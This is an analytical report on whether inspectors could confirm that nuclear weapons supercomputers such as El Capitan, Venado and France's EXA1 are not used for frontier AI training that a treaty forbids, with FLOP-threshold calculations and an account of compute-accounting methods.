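# Verifying the absence of frontier AI training on nuclear weapons supercomputers

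## Weapons simulation, AI training limits and the inspection problem

Several nuclear-armed states use their largest government supercomputers to simulate nuclear weapons. The programs are secret, but much of the hardware is ordinary. A weapons supercomputer, meaning one that a nuclear-armed state uses wholly or partly for classified weapons simulation, can contain chips that could also train a large artificial intelligence (AI) model. If states agreed to limit AI training, they would have to decide what to do about these machines. The owner, or host state, would want to convince a foreign government or an international body (the inspecting party) that no prohibited training takes place on them, without revealing anything about its weapons. If nobody could check these machines, a state could use them to train the models it had promised not to train.

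### Why states simulate their weapons

Until 1992, American weapons designers could resolve doubts about a warhead by exploding one underground. In 1995 the government launched the Stockpile Stewardship Program to keep the existing arsenal safe and reliable through experiments, engineering and computation (National Nuclear Security Administration [NNSA], 2024). NNSA is the branch of the US Department of Energy in charge of the warheads. It says simulations on El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, will help evaluate the performance, safety and reliability of American weapons without explosive tests (NNSA, 2024).

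Warheads age in storage, and laboratories sometimes modify them. According to *Nuclear Weapons Drove Supercomputing, And May Now Drive It Into The Clouds*, an article in the trade publication The Next Platform, the laboratories must predict with very little uncertainty whether a weapon several decades old will still work, and whether a change to it has done harm, without setting it off. They combine records of past explosions with physical experiments in Nevada and decades of earlier simulations.

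A weapons code is a classified program that simulates how a nuclear weapon or its parts behave. It divides a digital model of the weapon into many small cells, stores the density, temperature and pressure of each, and calculates how every cell affects its neighbours over a tiny interval of time. It repeats this for one interval after another to simulate how the conventional explosive detonates, the metal moves and the nuclear reactions release energy.

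Simulating a weapon in finer detail takes far more computation. Making the cells ten times finer in each of three directions requires a thousand times as many cells, and because smaller cells call for shorter time steps, it also requires about ten times as many steps. The total computation grows roughly ten thousandfold. According to a US National Academies report quoted by The Next Platform, a simulation that now takes several weeks would take a year or more at the higher resolution, even with ideal scaling on larger machines. A weapons laboratory can therefore always use more computing power than it has, so neither a large machine there nor a job that occupies it for weeks is evidence of a hidden purpose.

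The problem applies most to the United States, Russia, France, Britain and China, which have spent heavily on computers for this work. According to The Next Platform, India, Pakistan and North Korea developed nuclear weapons without becoming supercomputing powers.

### Training runs and the counting of FLOP

Training an AI model is also a long, repetitive calculation, though of another sort. A model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters. The training program feeds in examples, measures how far the model's output falls short, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. One such process from start to finish is a training run. Its size is the total number of floating-point operations it takes, or FLOP, each of them a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP is a total, like kilometres driven; FLOP per second is a speed. For a number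 of chips N, each with a top speed s, which work at a fraction u of that speed for a time t:

total FLOP = N × s × u × t

A small machine can reach any total if it runs for long enough.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published a full draft treaty built on this measure. The institute is a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, whereas the number of operations is relatively easy to define and measure. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 for the idea of a numerical cap. That treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear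 tests to 150 kilotons.

However, a fixed limit on training computation becomes less strict as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a limit left unchanged for three years would end up allowing models that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. The draft addresses this by letting the parties lower the limits and, much more controversially, by restricting research on algorithms.

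The training threshold, the number of FLOP above which a rule restricts a run or requires a report, is not settled. The draft would forbid any run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require prior approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. That is a severe limit, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the drafters placed near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and gives the developer extra duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and requires developers of models above it to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Neither law forbids large runs or gives a foreign government the right to inspect a computer, but their thresholds suggest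 how much higher than the draft's a negotiated limit might be.

A limit on training runs also needs a rule about hardware. The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip that performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Any group of chips that share a site or a fast network and together exceed 16 H100-equivalents is a covered cluster, which the state must place in a declared facility and open to monitoring. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because so few chips, on optimistic assumptions about efficiency, would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The rule applies regardless of why the chips were bought. The draft's definition of AI chips can include hardware designed for something else that an owner could effectively repurpose, and its examples of covered clusters include "every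 supercomputer", so on its face the text covers the weapons laboratories' machines.

Governments are not close to signing such an agreement. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue about AI, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another exchange by the end of November, and a channel for communication about AI incidents. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare practices for testing advanced models before release, as Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reported.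 Afterwards, he said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these announcements includes a cap on training runs or inspection of computers. The specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought a mechanism for incident notification might emerge, but did not expect talks on comprehensive AI governance. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and propose starting with confidence-building and transparency.

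### Presence and absence

Even if a limit were in force, a state would find it much harder to prove that it had not trained a powerful model than to prove that it had, which it could do by demonstrating the model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes this as an asymmetric burden of proof and observes that the established way to prove possession of nuclear weapons is to detonate one. No single act proves absence. An inspector who visits a computer hall and finds a simulation running has evidence only about that day.

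Satellites and spies can reveal roughly how large a computer hall is and perhaps what hardware it holds. That is not enough to tell whether the computer is training AI, because the same chips can run very different programs and most of what they compute leaves no trace outside the hall.

Chips are countable and each has only so many hours in a year, which helps the inspecting party. Harack and colleagues reason that the more of that capacity the host can account for, the smaller any prohibited activity hidden in the remainder must be. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call the procedure compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The host keeps a register of what its chips have done, the inspecting party checks it, and the host then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

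What counts as too few depends on the threshold. A hypothetical machine of 10,000 H100-equivalents offers 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If it trains at the efficiency the draft agreement assumes, division gives the following.

| Size of run | Where the figure comes from | H100-hours needed | Time on the whole machine | Share of a year's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft by Scher and colleagues | 281,000 | 28 hours | 0.3% |
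| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | 2.8 million | 12 days | 3.2% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California law | 28 million | 117 days | 32% |

If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, a host could demonstrate compliance by accounting convincingly for three quarters of the machine's year. At 10²⁴, it could leave little more than one day unexplained, and an inspection that covered 95 per cent of the year would still leave time for fifteen runs of the forbidden size. Proving absence at the stricter thresholds therefore requires an account of practically everything the machine does.

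Even a complete account of one machine may not rule out frontier training, because developers can split a training run across several sites, and unexplained hours at each site add up. A register also covers only the chips the inspecting party knows about. Harack and colleagues point out that secret chip production would make the whole account misleading. Both problems apply to any data centre.

A weapons supercomputer differs from other data centres in how its register can be checked. An entry such as "weapons simulation, nine days" is only a claim, and Scher and Thiergart discuss two ways to test such claims. Inspectors could re-run a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart consider hard to do at any site. Inspectors could also use workload classification, which infers the kind of program from measurements such as power consumption. Scher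 and Thiergart judge this difficult against a state that is trying to deceive, but more feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code to learn what an honestly labelled job looks like. At a weapons laboratory, both a full re-run and access to the code would put the weapons code at risk.

How much certainty states would demand is a political matter, and it has varied between past treaties. Harack and colleagues explain that the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. States worked on verification for decades before they would agree to ban chemical weapons. An agreement on frontier AI, the largest and most capable models, would probably be closer to the chemical case, since governments that thought the matter important enough for a treaty would also fear being cheated.

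### The argument that absence cannot be confirmed

These difficulties combine into an argument with four premises:

1. The machine could carry out a prohibited training run.
2. The host state cannot show the machine's ordinary work to foreigners.
3. Outside measurements cannot settle what the machine is running.
4. No form of controlled access can settle it without exposing secrets.

Therefore the inspecting party cannot confirm that no prohibited training takes place.

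The conclusion depends on every one of these premises. If the machine were too weak for a prohibited run, its hardware alone would prove compliance. If foreign inspectors could see its ordinary work, they could read the programs and check each entry in the register. If a power meter or network tap could reliably distinguish training from simulation, inspectors would not need to enter the hall. If some form of access were discreet enough, inspectors could use it to resolve whatever the meter could not.

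Most of these questions are matters of degree. Whether the machine is powerful enough depends on the threshold. Only some facts are secret; NNSA publishes El Capitan's speed but not its codes. Outside measurements only need to explain enough of the machine's use that the remaining hours are too few for a violation. For the hypothetical machine above, that allowance ranges from about a day to nearly four months.

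The claim about controlled access is the strongest, because it rules out every method, including those not yet built. Harack and colleagues give some reason to doubt it. They accept that transparency and security conflict, but argue that the severity of the conflict depends on how sensitive the information is, how much a procedure reveals beyond compliance, and how much the other side's intelligence services already know. A procedure that revealed only compliance might create no conflict. They also think that a few years of serious effort could make rules about data-centre computing verifiable, using purpose-built monitoring hardware and a jointly verified data centre for confidential checks. They reach this view while assuming that militaries will use AI for secret work.

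Yet the same authors advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible, and the draft agreement asks its parties to avoid housing AI chips alongside unrelated computers. A weapons supercomputer that can also train AI doesn't allow this separation, since the same chips could run a secret simulation and later train a model. The host must also believe that an inspection procedure is safe. Harack and colleagues recall that Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose the workings of his security apparatus to foreign powers. A refusal to admit inspectors would prove little about AI training, because an innocent host has the same weapons secrets to protect as a guilty one.

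## The supercomputers used for nuclear weapons work and the AI run on them

Inspectors would first need a list of machines. Outsiders can compile most of the list for the United States because NNSA and its laboratories name their large computers, describe the chips and often announce when a machine moves to a classified network. France publishes less. For China and Russia, outsiders rely mainly on American accusations, purchase records and a few official remarks.

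### El Capitan

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is the fastest computer that any government openly devotes to nuclear weapons. It cost $600 million, according to Live Science's *World's fastest supercomputer 'El Capitan' goes online*. Each of its AMD MI300A chips combines a general-purpose processor (CPU) with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI training. Auten and Epperly explain in *The Road to El Capitan* that both halves share one pool of memory, so programs spend less time moving data between them.

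Published counts of these chips differ. The technical reference page *El Capitan* lists 11,136 nodes, the individual computers that make up the machine, with four chips in each, or 44,544 in all. An article in the 3D-printing trade press, *Aires Tide Designed with AI, Supercomputers, and 3D Printing*, gives 43,808. That matches the machine's first benchmark record, which lists 11,039,616 cores at 252 per chip, so several hundred chips were apparently not used in that run. The June 2026 benchmark entry lists 11,340,000 cores, or 45,000 chips. That is more than the machine had at its debut, so Livermore has probably added some. The lowest and highest figures differ by almost 1,200 chips, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would regulate any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, so inspectors would need a count they could check themselves.

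TOP500 has ranked the world's fastest computers since 1993 by how quickly they solve an enormous set of linear equations. El Capitan took first place in November 2024 with 1.742 exaflops, or 1.742 quintillion operations a second, in a run that lasted an hour and three quarters. A later run reached 1.809 exaflops. In June 2026 a new Chinese machine, LineShine, entered the list at 2.198 exaflops and pushed El Capitan into second place, as TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) shows. The top ten stayed the same in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). El Capitan draws 29.7 megawatts during the test and 34.8 at its peak. Livermore rebuilt the site's power and cooling to supply 85 megawatts.

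The main TOP500 ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic (double precision), which weapons simulation needs because rounding errors would spoil the results at lower precision. AI training can use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which GPUs handle much faster. On a separate TOP500 test that mixes precisions, El Capitan comes first with 16.7 exaflops, while LineShine, which has no GPUs, comes fourth with 7.9. Specialists interviewed by Reuters therefore warned against treating the main ranking as a ranking for AI (The Express Tribune, 2026).

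El Capitan began on an unclassified network, where researchers used it for a prize-winning tsunami forecast. *Wrap up* (Salem, 2024) reports that Livermore officials planned to move it to the classified network in mid-March 2025, and NNSA's *Quarterly Highlights* (2025) dates the move to the end of that month. Weapons designers then used it for the Annual Assessment Review, the yearly judgement on the state of the American arsenal. They ran sets of three-dimensional simulations at medium resolution and several more at high resolution.

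Scientists from all three American weapons laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, share El Capitan. They work on both old and new warheads, including the W87-1 and the W93, two warheads under development that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory named when it unveiled the machine. In its annual report, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) also lists fusion research, the behaviour of materials under extreme conditions, nonproliferation and counterterrorism. A classified job on El Capitan may therefore be unrelated to warhead design, and the United States might still refuse to explain it. Livermore does unclassified work on a smaller companion machine, Tuolumne.

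### The other American machines

| Machine | Laboratory | Main chips | Status | Classified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | About 45,000 AMD MI300A | In use | Yes, since March 2025 |
| Venado | Los Alamos | 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper; 920 CPU-only Grace | In use | Yes, since 2025 |
| Lynx | Livermore | Intel Xeon CPUs in 952 nodes | In use since 2026 | Some of its work |
| Mission | Los Alamos | NVIDIA Vera Rubin | Due 2027–2028 | Planned |
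| Vision | Los Alamos | NVIDIA Vera Rubin | Due 2027–2028 | Planned for open research |

Venado is far smaller than El Capitan, but its builders designed it with AI in mind. Los Alamos first used it for open research on materials, disease and energy grids. NNSA (2025) says the laboratory always planned to move it to a secure network afterwards. All three weapons laboratories can now use it.

Lynx is a more conventional machine. Matt Leininger, a Livermore strategist, told Nextgov/FCW in *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* that it would handle some classified workloads, with simulation as its "bread and butter", and that the laboratory was still working out how to add AI. Clusters of ordinary CPUs are poorly suited to training large models, so not every weapons supercomputer is well suited to AI. Still, the supplier designed Lynx's 400-gigabit network for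 both simulation and AI, according to Jamison (2026), in *Cornelis Networks Deploys Lynx Supercomputing Cluster at LLNL*.

The Department of Energy first announced the Mission and Vision supercomputers in October 2025 (Bennet, 2026, *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*). The plan at that time was to use Mission for classified weapons work and Vision for open science. NNSA (2026) did not repeat that division when it gave details in July, but it said the machines' Vera Rubin platform would support both conventional computing and AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

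The laboratories have limited control over how well their machines suit AI. For more than a decade Sandia bought the chips for its weapons simulations from mainstream firms such as NVIDIA and AMD, which now increasingly design for AI customers. Reuters' *As chip industry chases AI, US national labs look to newcomers* (2026) cites an analyst who says that the double-precision performance of NVIDIA's Rubin chips has declined by some measures. NVIDIA says it remains committed to scientific computing. Sandia has also tested chips from NextSilicon, an Israeli start-up, and they passed a set of general supercomputing tests in May 2026. If the laboratories turned to such specialised chips, a future weapons supercomputer might be less useful for training AI, although the next two large machines at Los Alamos suggest the opposite.

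### China, France, Russia and Britain

TOP500 relies on owners to run its test and submit the result, so a machine may be missing only because its owner did not submit one. China's entries fell from 63 to 46 in the June 2025 list, when TOP500 noted that China had again added no new machine. By November 2026 China had 18 entries and the United States had 163, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). Part of the decline comes from old machines dropping off the list as faster ones arrive. But specialists, including TOP500's co-founder Jack Dongarra, have said for several years that China also runs exascale machines, which perform at least a quintillion operations a second, and has never submitted them. The Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest* (2026) calls the top five the only "publicly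 verified" exascale computers. China has now submitted LineShine, but TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) records no other big Chinese system in November.

The China Academy of Engineering Physics designs China's nuclear warheads but doesn't publish an inventory of the computers it uses to simulate them, so the most specific claims come from the US government. In 1997 the US Commerce Department put the academy on its Entity List of foreign organisations to which American firms may not export controlled goods without a licence. In February 2015 it added China's National University of Defense Technology and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The department said it believed the university's Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers served "nuclear explosive activities". In April 2021 it added the centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, along with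 three chip companies, and accused the group of involvement in computers for China's military or for weapons of mass destruction.

These are allegations by a rival government, which published its conclusions without the evidence behind them. The 2015 accusation is specific to nuclear work, while the 2021 one covers several military purposes and does not establish that any particular centre runs weapons codes. LineShine, the world's fastest listed computer, is in the Shenzhen centre and so belongs to an organisation on the Entity List. The claim that it simulates warheads would be an inference from its location. China's national centres also serve universities and companies, and weapons designers, if they use the centres at all, may be one group of users among many.

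The evidence about the academy's own purchases is firmer. In January 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported, based on procurement documents, that the academy had bought American chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years, including Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. It bought them through resellers despite the export ban. The documents show that the academy could get such hardware in modest quantities. They do not show whether it has one main weapons computer or several, how large they are, or whether it trains AI on them.

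France is much more open. The military applications division of its atomic energy commission, the CEA, says that simulation replaced nuclear testing after the last French explosion in 1996. To run these simulations, it has bought several generations of machines named Tera, and then EXA1, from the French manufacturer Bull and its successors. It has installed EXA1 in stages since 2021. It has also submitted machines to TOP500. One part of EXA1 uses NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips, as Venado does, so France too has weapons computers with hardware that suits AI. The public record does not show how the division allocates the machine's time, so any claim that it trains AI models of any size on these computers would be an inference.

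In Russia, the best-known weapons laboratory is the Institute of Experimental Physics at Sarov, a closed city east of Moscow. It belongs to the state nuclear corporation Rosatom, which discusses its supercomputers publicly and sells some of its engineering software to industry. In 2011 the institute announced a one-petaflop machine (a thousandth of an exaflop). Outsiders do not know its current computing capacity. The Russian machines that have ranked well in TOP500 during the 2020s belong to companies such as Yandex and Sberbank. The United States put the Sarov institute on the Entity List in 1997, which restricts its purchases.

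In February 2018 the press office of Russia's nuclear weapons institute at Sarov confirmed that employees had tried to mine cryptocurrency on its computing equipment. According to Russian media, guards noticed when the employees connected a supercomputer to the internet. A weapons supercomputer can evidently run work that its managers never approved, at least for a while. The case also suggests that host states watch these machines closely for their own reasons, and that someone who needed no outside connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

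Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, at Aldermaston, also says that it relies on supercomputers in the absence of nuclear tests. It announced a Cray machine called Vulcan in 2020, but gives little detail about what the machine runs.

### AI inside the weapons laboratories

The American laboratories openly use AI. When Livermore unveiled El Capitan in November 2024, it said the machine would support "intelligent AI assistants trained on classified data". It also mentioned using AI to discover materials, improve designs and build digital twins, which are computer models continually updated to match a real object.

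By August 2025, the Los Alamos weapons laboratory was running OpenAI's o-series models on Venado, a classified supercomputer. These commercial models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were among the most advanced of the time. OpenAI had trained them elsewhere. Los Alamos's director, Thom Mason, called this the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computer of this kind. NNSA listed plutonium ageing and safeguards against biological threats among the subjects studied on Venado.

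Other uses are more routine. Nearly all of Livermore's employees use LivChat, the laboratory's own generative AI tool. At Sandia, researchers have built an AI agent that simplifies the digital model of a component before simulation. A user can tell it to remove all holes below a certain size, and it does in about a second what used to take hours or days. Sandia's team on the W93 warhead also used AI tools to bring new design changes into an existing model, and reported simulations 35 times faster on a new GPU machine. The speedup came from new hardware and numerical methods as well as AI, so it's impossible to tell how much the AI contributed.

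On 24 November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order, bringing this work into a larger Department of Energy programme to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and apply AI to research. The order provides for training scientific foundation models on government data, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). A foundation model is a broadly trained model that users adapt to many tasks. The programme therefore includes training models as well as using finished ones. It also covers civilian laboratories, and NNSA will use the shared AI infrastructure for its own research problems, as Exchange Monitor's *Gil* (2026) reported.

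NNSA's first demonstration under the programme was Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle. NNSA scientists designed it with AI and simulation on Venado and El Capitan, made it with 3D printing, and in May 2026 dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over an army test range in Utah. NNSA (2026) says that development was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing. These are the agency's own figures, and they cover the whole process, not just the AI. Because the project used both AI and simulation on the same two machines, an inspector could not tell from a register entry that read "Aires Tide" how many chip-hours had gone to AI.

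Some of this work is also moving off the supercomputers. Livermore is the main data centre for a classified computing hub that links the weapons complex, according to the annual report of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service, built with Amazon Web Services, for information up to Secret/Restricted Data. Restricted Data is the American legal category for secrets about nuclear weapons and the production of their materials. The agency plans to use the cloud for simulation, engineering and data analysis, and for its first Genesis Mission work. It has not disclosed how many AI chips the cloud contains. Inspectors who had only a list of named weapons supercomputers would miss this cloud.

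### Using a model and training one

The laboratories' announcements use "AI" for activities that require enormously different amounts of computation. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to process one token, a fragment of text roughly the length of a short word, and about six to learn from it. The chatbot figures below assume a model like DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. The scientific model figures assume a hypothetical model with 100 million parameters.

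| Activity | What happens to the parameters | Example | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a supplied model | They stay fixed | 1 billion tokens processed | 7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Fine-tuning it | They shift slightly, starting from the finished model | 1 billion tokens of laboratory documents | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Training a small scientific model | They start at random and learn one narrow task | 10 billion data points from simulations | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
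| Training a frontier model | They start at random and learn from a vast collection of text | 14.8 trillion tokens, as for DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ |

In this example, fine-tuning takes about one fifteen-thousandth of the computation of the original training and would fall well below 10²² FLOP, the draft treaty's threshold for requiring approval. Small scientific models take even less computation. Physicists often train them on the results of a slow simulation to estimate further results almost instantly, and might train hundreds in a year without coming near any proposed limit.

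Venado runs models supplied by OpenAI. It is less clear how Livermore would make the assistants planned for El Capitan, because "trained on classified data" could mean fine-tuning a finished model or building one from the beginning. Fine-tuning seems more likely because it costs far less and the laboratories already have access to commercial models, but this is an inference. The Genesis Mission's scientific foundation models could range from narrow tools to models that require very large training runs. NNSA has not announced training a frontier model on any of these machines.

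A treaty could not rely on the names of these activities alone. Developers of reasoning models, for instance, often improve a finished model through reinforcement learning, in which they have it attempt problems many times and adjust its parameters towards the successful attempts. This counts as adapting an existing model, yet it can use a large amount of computation. An agreement would also have to settle whether the total includes the FLOP used by the original developer. Including them could put a laboratory over the limit after an afternoon of fine-tuning a frontier model, while excluding them would let a state divide one long training run into stages and declare each as a small adjustment to the last.

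A ban on all AI would avoid these questions and be simpler to check, since any trace of a model would prove a violation. But the United States would be in breach immediately, because OpenAI's models run on Venado and all three weapons laboratories routinely use AI tools. It would have to dismantle a programme that its president ordered and that its weapons designers now depend on for some of their work. No American government seems likely to accept that just to limit training. Inspectors could therefore test only whether training had exceeded the threshold.

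Livermore has already announced that it runs AI on El Capitan, so an inspector who found AI software there, or measured activity typical of a neural network, would learn nothing new. To rule out frontier training, the inspector would have to establish how many operations went into changing a model's parameters, and whether separate jobs belonged to one training run. The host could not resolve this simply by opening its AI work to inspection while keeping its simulations closed. An assistant trained on classified data may reproduce some of that data in its answers, so the host would need to protect the assistant's parameters too.

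## How large a model a weapons supercomputer could train

The argument's first premise is that a weapons supercomputer could carry out a prohibited training run. Outsiders can test this without entering the building, because the number of chips and their speed are close to public knowledge. They would mainly have to guess how efficiently the machine would train a model.

### Sixty-four bits and sixteen

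Livermore advertises El Capitan at 2.79 exaflops. LLNL's *Reference Systems*, the laboratory's list of its computers, gives 2,792.9 petaflops for 44,544 chips, or 62.7 trillion operations a second per chip. AMD's data sheet for the chip, the MI300A, lists 61.3 trillion for standard 64-bit arithmetic and 980.6 trillion for 16-bit (AMD, 2025). The advertised speed is therefore for 64-bit arithmetic, and the chip is sixteen times faster at the 16-bit arithmetic that AI training uses.

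A 64-bit number has about sixteen significant digits and a 16-bit number about three. The circuits that multiply short numbers are smaller, so many more fit on a chip, and short numbers take less time to fetch from memory. AI training tolerates the loss of accuracy because it makes a huge number of small adjustments, and the rounding errors mostly cancel out. Some developers now train partly at 8 bits, where the MI300A is twice as fast as at 16 bits.

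The data sheet also lists figures twice as high, which apply when enough of the numbers in a calculation are zeros, in a regular pattern, for the chip to skip them. Training rarely meets that condition, so the calculation below uses the lower, "dense" figures. An agreement would have to specify which figures to use, since a host and an inspecting party could otherwise reach estimates that differ by a factor of two from the same data sheet.

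Using shorter numbers speeds up some machines far more than others. Tom's Hardware reports that Lux, a new civilian machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, ranked only fourteenth in the November 2026 TOP500 list. It runs at 317 petaflops with 64-bit numbers and 20 exaflops with 8-bit numbers, which is 63 times as fast. LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads the list, runs only 3.6 times as fast in mixed precision as it does with 64-bit numbers.

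### The calculation for El Capitan

With the lowest published count of chips, the arithmetic runs as follows:

- 43,808 chips × 980.6 trillion operations a second = 43 exaflops at 16 bits
- 43 exaflops ÷ 989 trillion operations a second = 43,400 H100-equivalents
- 43 exaflops × 40% utilisation = 17.2 exaflops in actual training
- 17.2 exaflops × 31.5 million seconds = 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year

The highest published count would add less than 3 per cent. Utilisation, the share of peak speed that a run achieves, matters far more. It falls well short of 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and other chips.

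The 40 per cent is an assumption based on comparable machines. In 2023, researchers at Oak Ridge reported 32 to 38 per cent when they tested models of up to a trillion parameters on part of Frontier, an older supercomputer with AMD chips and the same type of network. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for the largest version of its Llama 3 model, which it trained on up to 16,000 H100s. El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflops on the TOP500 mixed-precision test, a little under 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak, although that test involves solving equations rather than training a model.

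Memory would not be an obstacle. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters needs 16 terabytes, plus working space. El Capitan has about 6,100 terabytes of memory.

The table compares this capacity with the proposed thresholds and with two well-known models, whose sizes are estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies training runs using public information. It puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and xAI's Grok 4, the largest run it lists, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Of the last two columns, one halves the assumed utilisation and the other assumes 50 per cent utilisation at 8-bit precision, as Scher and colleagues do when they estimate the cost of training runs.

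| Size of run (FLOP) | Where the figure comes from | Time at 40%, 16-bit | Share of a year | Time at 20%, 16-bit | Time at 50%, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Draft by Scher and colleagues | 16 hours | 0.2% | 32 hours | 6.5 hours |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 6.7 days | 1.8% | 13 days | 2.7 days |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 | 13 days | 3.7% | 27 days | 5.4 days |
| 10²⁶ | California law | 67 days | 18% | 135 days | 27 days |
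| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 11 months | 92% | 22 months | 4.4 months |

At the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the premise is true by a wide margin, whichever column is used. El Capitan would reach that limit in about 17 hours. It would pass 10²² FLOP, above which the draft requires approval, in ten minutes. Scher and colleagues give two examples of near-frontier models only slightly above their limit, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. El Capitan could do either amount of computation in less than three and a half days, an amount of time a laboratory could lose to repairs in an ordinary year.

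The run could also be split into many sessions, because training programs regularly save the parameters and can resume from the last saved copy. A host could spread the 67 days needed for 10²⁶ FLOP over a year by training for about four and a half hours a night.

Still, a run of that size would use nearly a fifth of the year's computing at laboratories that already have more simulations to run than time to run them. It would be comparable in scale to frontier runs of early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released that February, was the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

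A training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy El Capitan for 48 weeks of the year. At 20 per cent utilisation, it would take more than a year. Weapons designers at three laboratories would notice that they had lost the use of the machine.

The newest frontier models may be larger still. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a leading training run in July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, would take 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and occupy El Capitan for more than four and a half years. This is an extrapolation, and even estimates for released models can be weak. Epoch AI labels its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, "speculative" because it is based mainly on comparisons with other models.

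The premise therefore fails if the threshold is high enough. If an agreement forbade only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, El Capitan would need 22 months of uninterrupted training to violate it, and the inspecting party could rely largely on the hardware's limits. All three thresholds in the table are far lower.

### Smaller and foreign machines

By the same arithmetic, a machine running at 40 per cent utilisation would need at least 80 H100-equivalents to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold within a year, 800 to reach 10²⁵ and 8,000 to reach 10²⁶.

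Venado has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each with an H100-generation GPU, which makes it equivalent to about 2,560 H100s. It would take eleven days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, sixteen weeks to reach 10²⁵ and more than three years to reach 10²⁶. Venado could therefore break the draft treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP limit about thirty times a year, though it would hardly matter under California's threshold of 10²⁶.

France's EXA1 could train a model of nearly the same size. The public benchmark entry for its Grace Hopper part lists 548,352 cores, or 2,688 chips at 204 cores each. The rest of EXA1 would add some computing power, but this part alone is enough to exceed a limit of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP.

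Mission, the next classified machine at Los Alamos, will use Rubin chips. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) counts the previous generation, the B200 and B300, as about 2.5 H100-equivalents each. If a Rubin chip is at least as fast as those, Mission would need at most 3,200 of them to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

LineShine, whose link to weapons work is unproven, is harder to assess. It has only CPUs, but its 7.9 exaflops on the mixed-precision test are almost half of El Capitan's score. If it could train at that speed, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 35 hours and 10²⁶ in about five months. Real training would probably be slower, since it requires the chips to exchange data in a different pattern than the test does. Even so, an inspecting party could not exclude a machine just because it had no GPUs.

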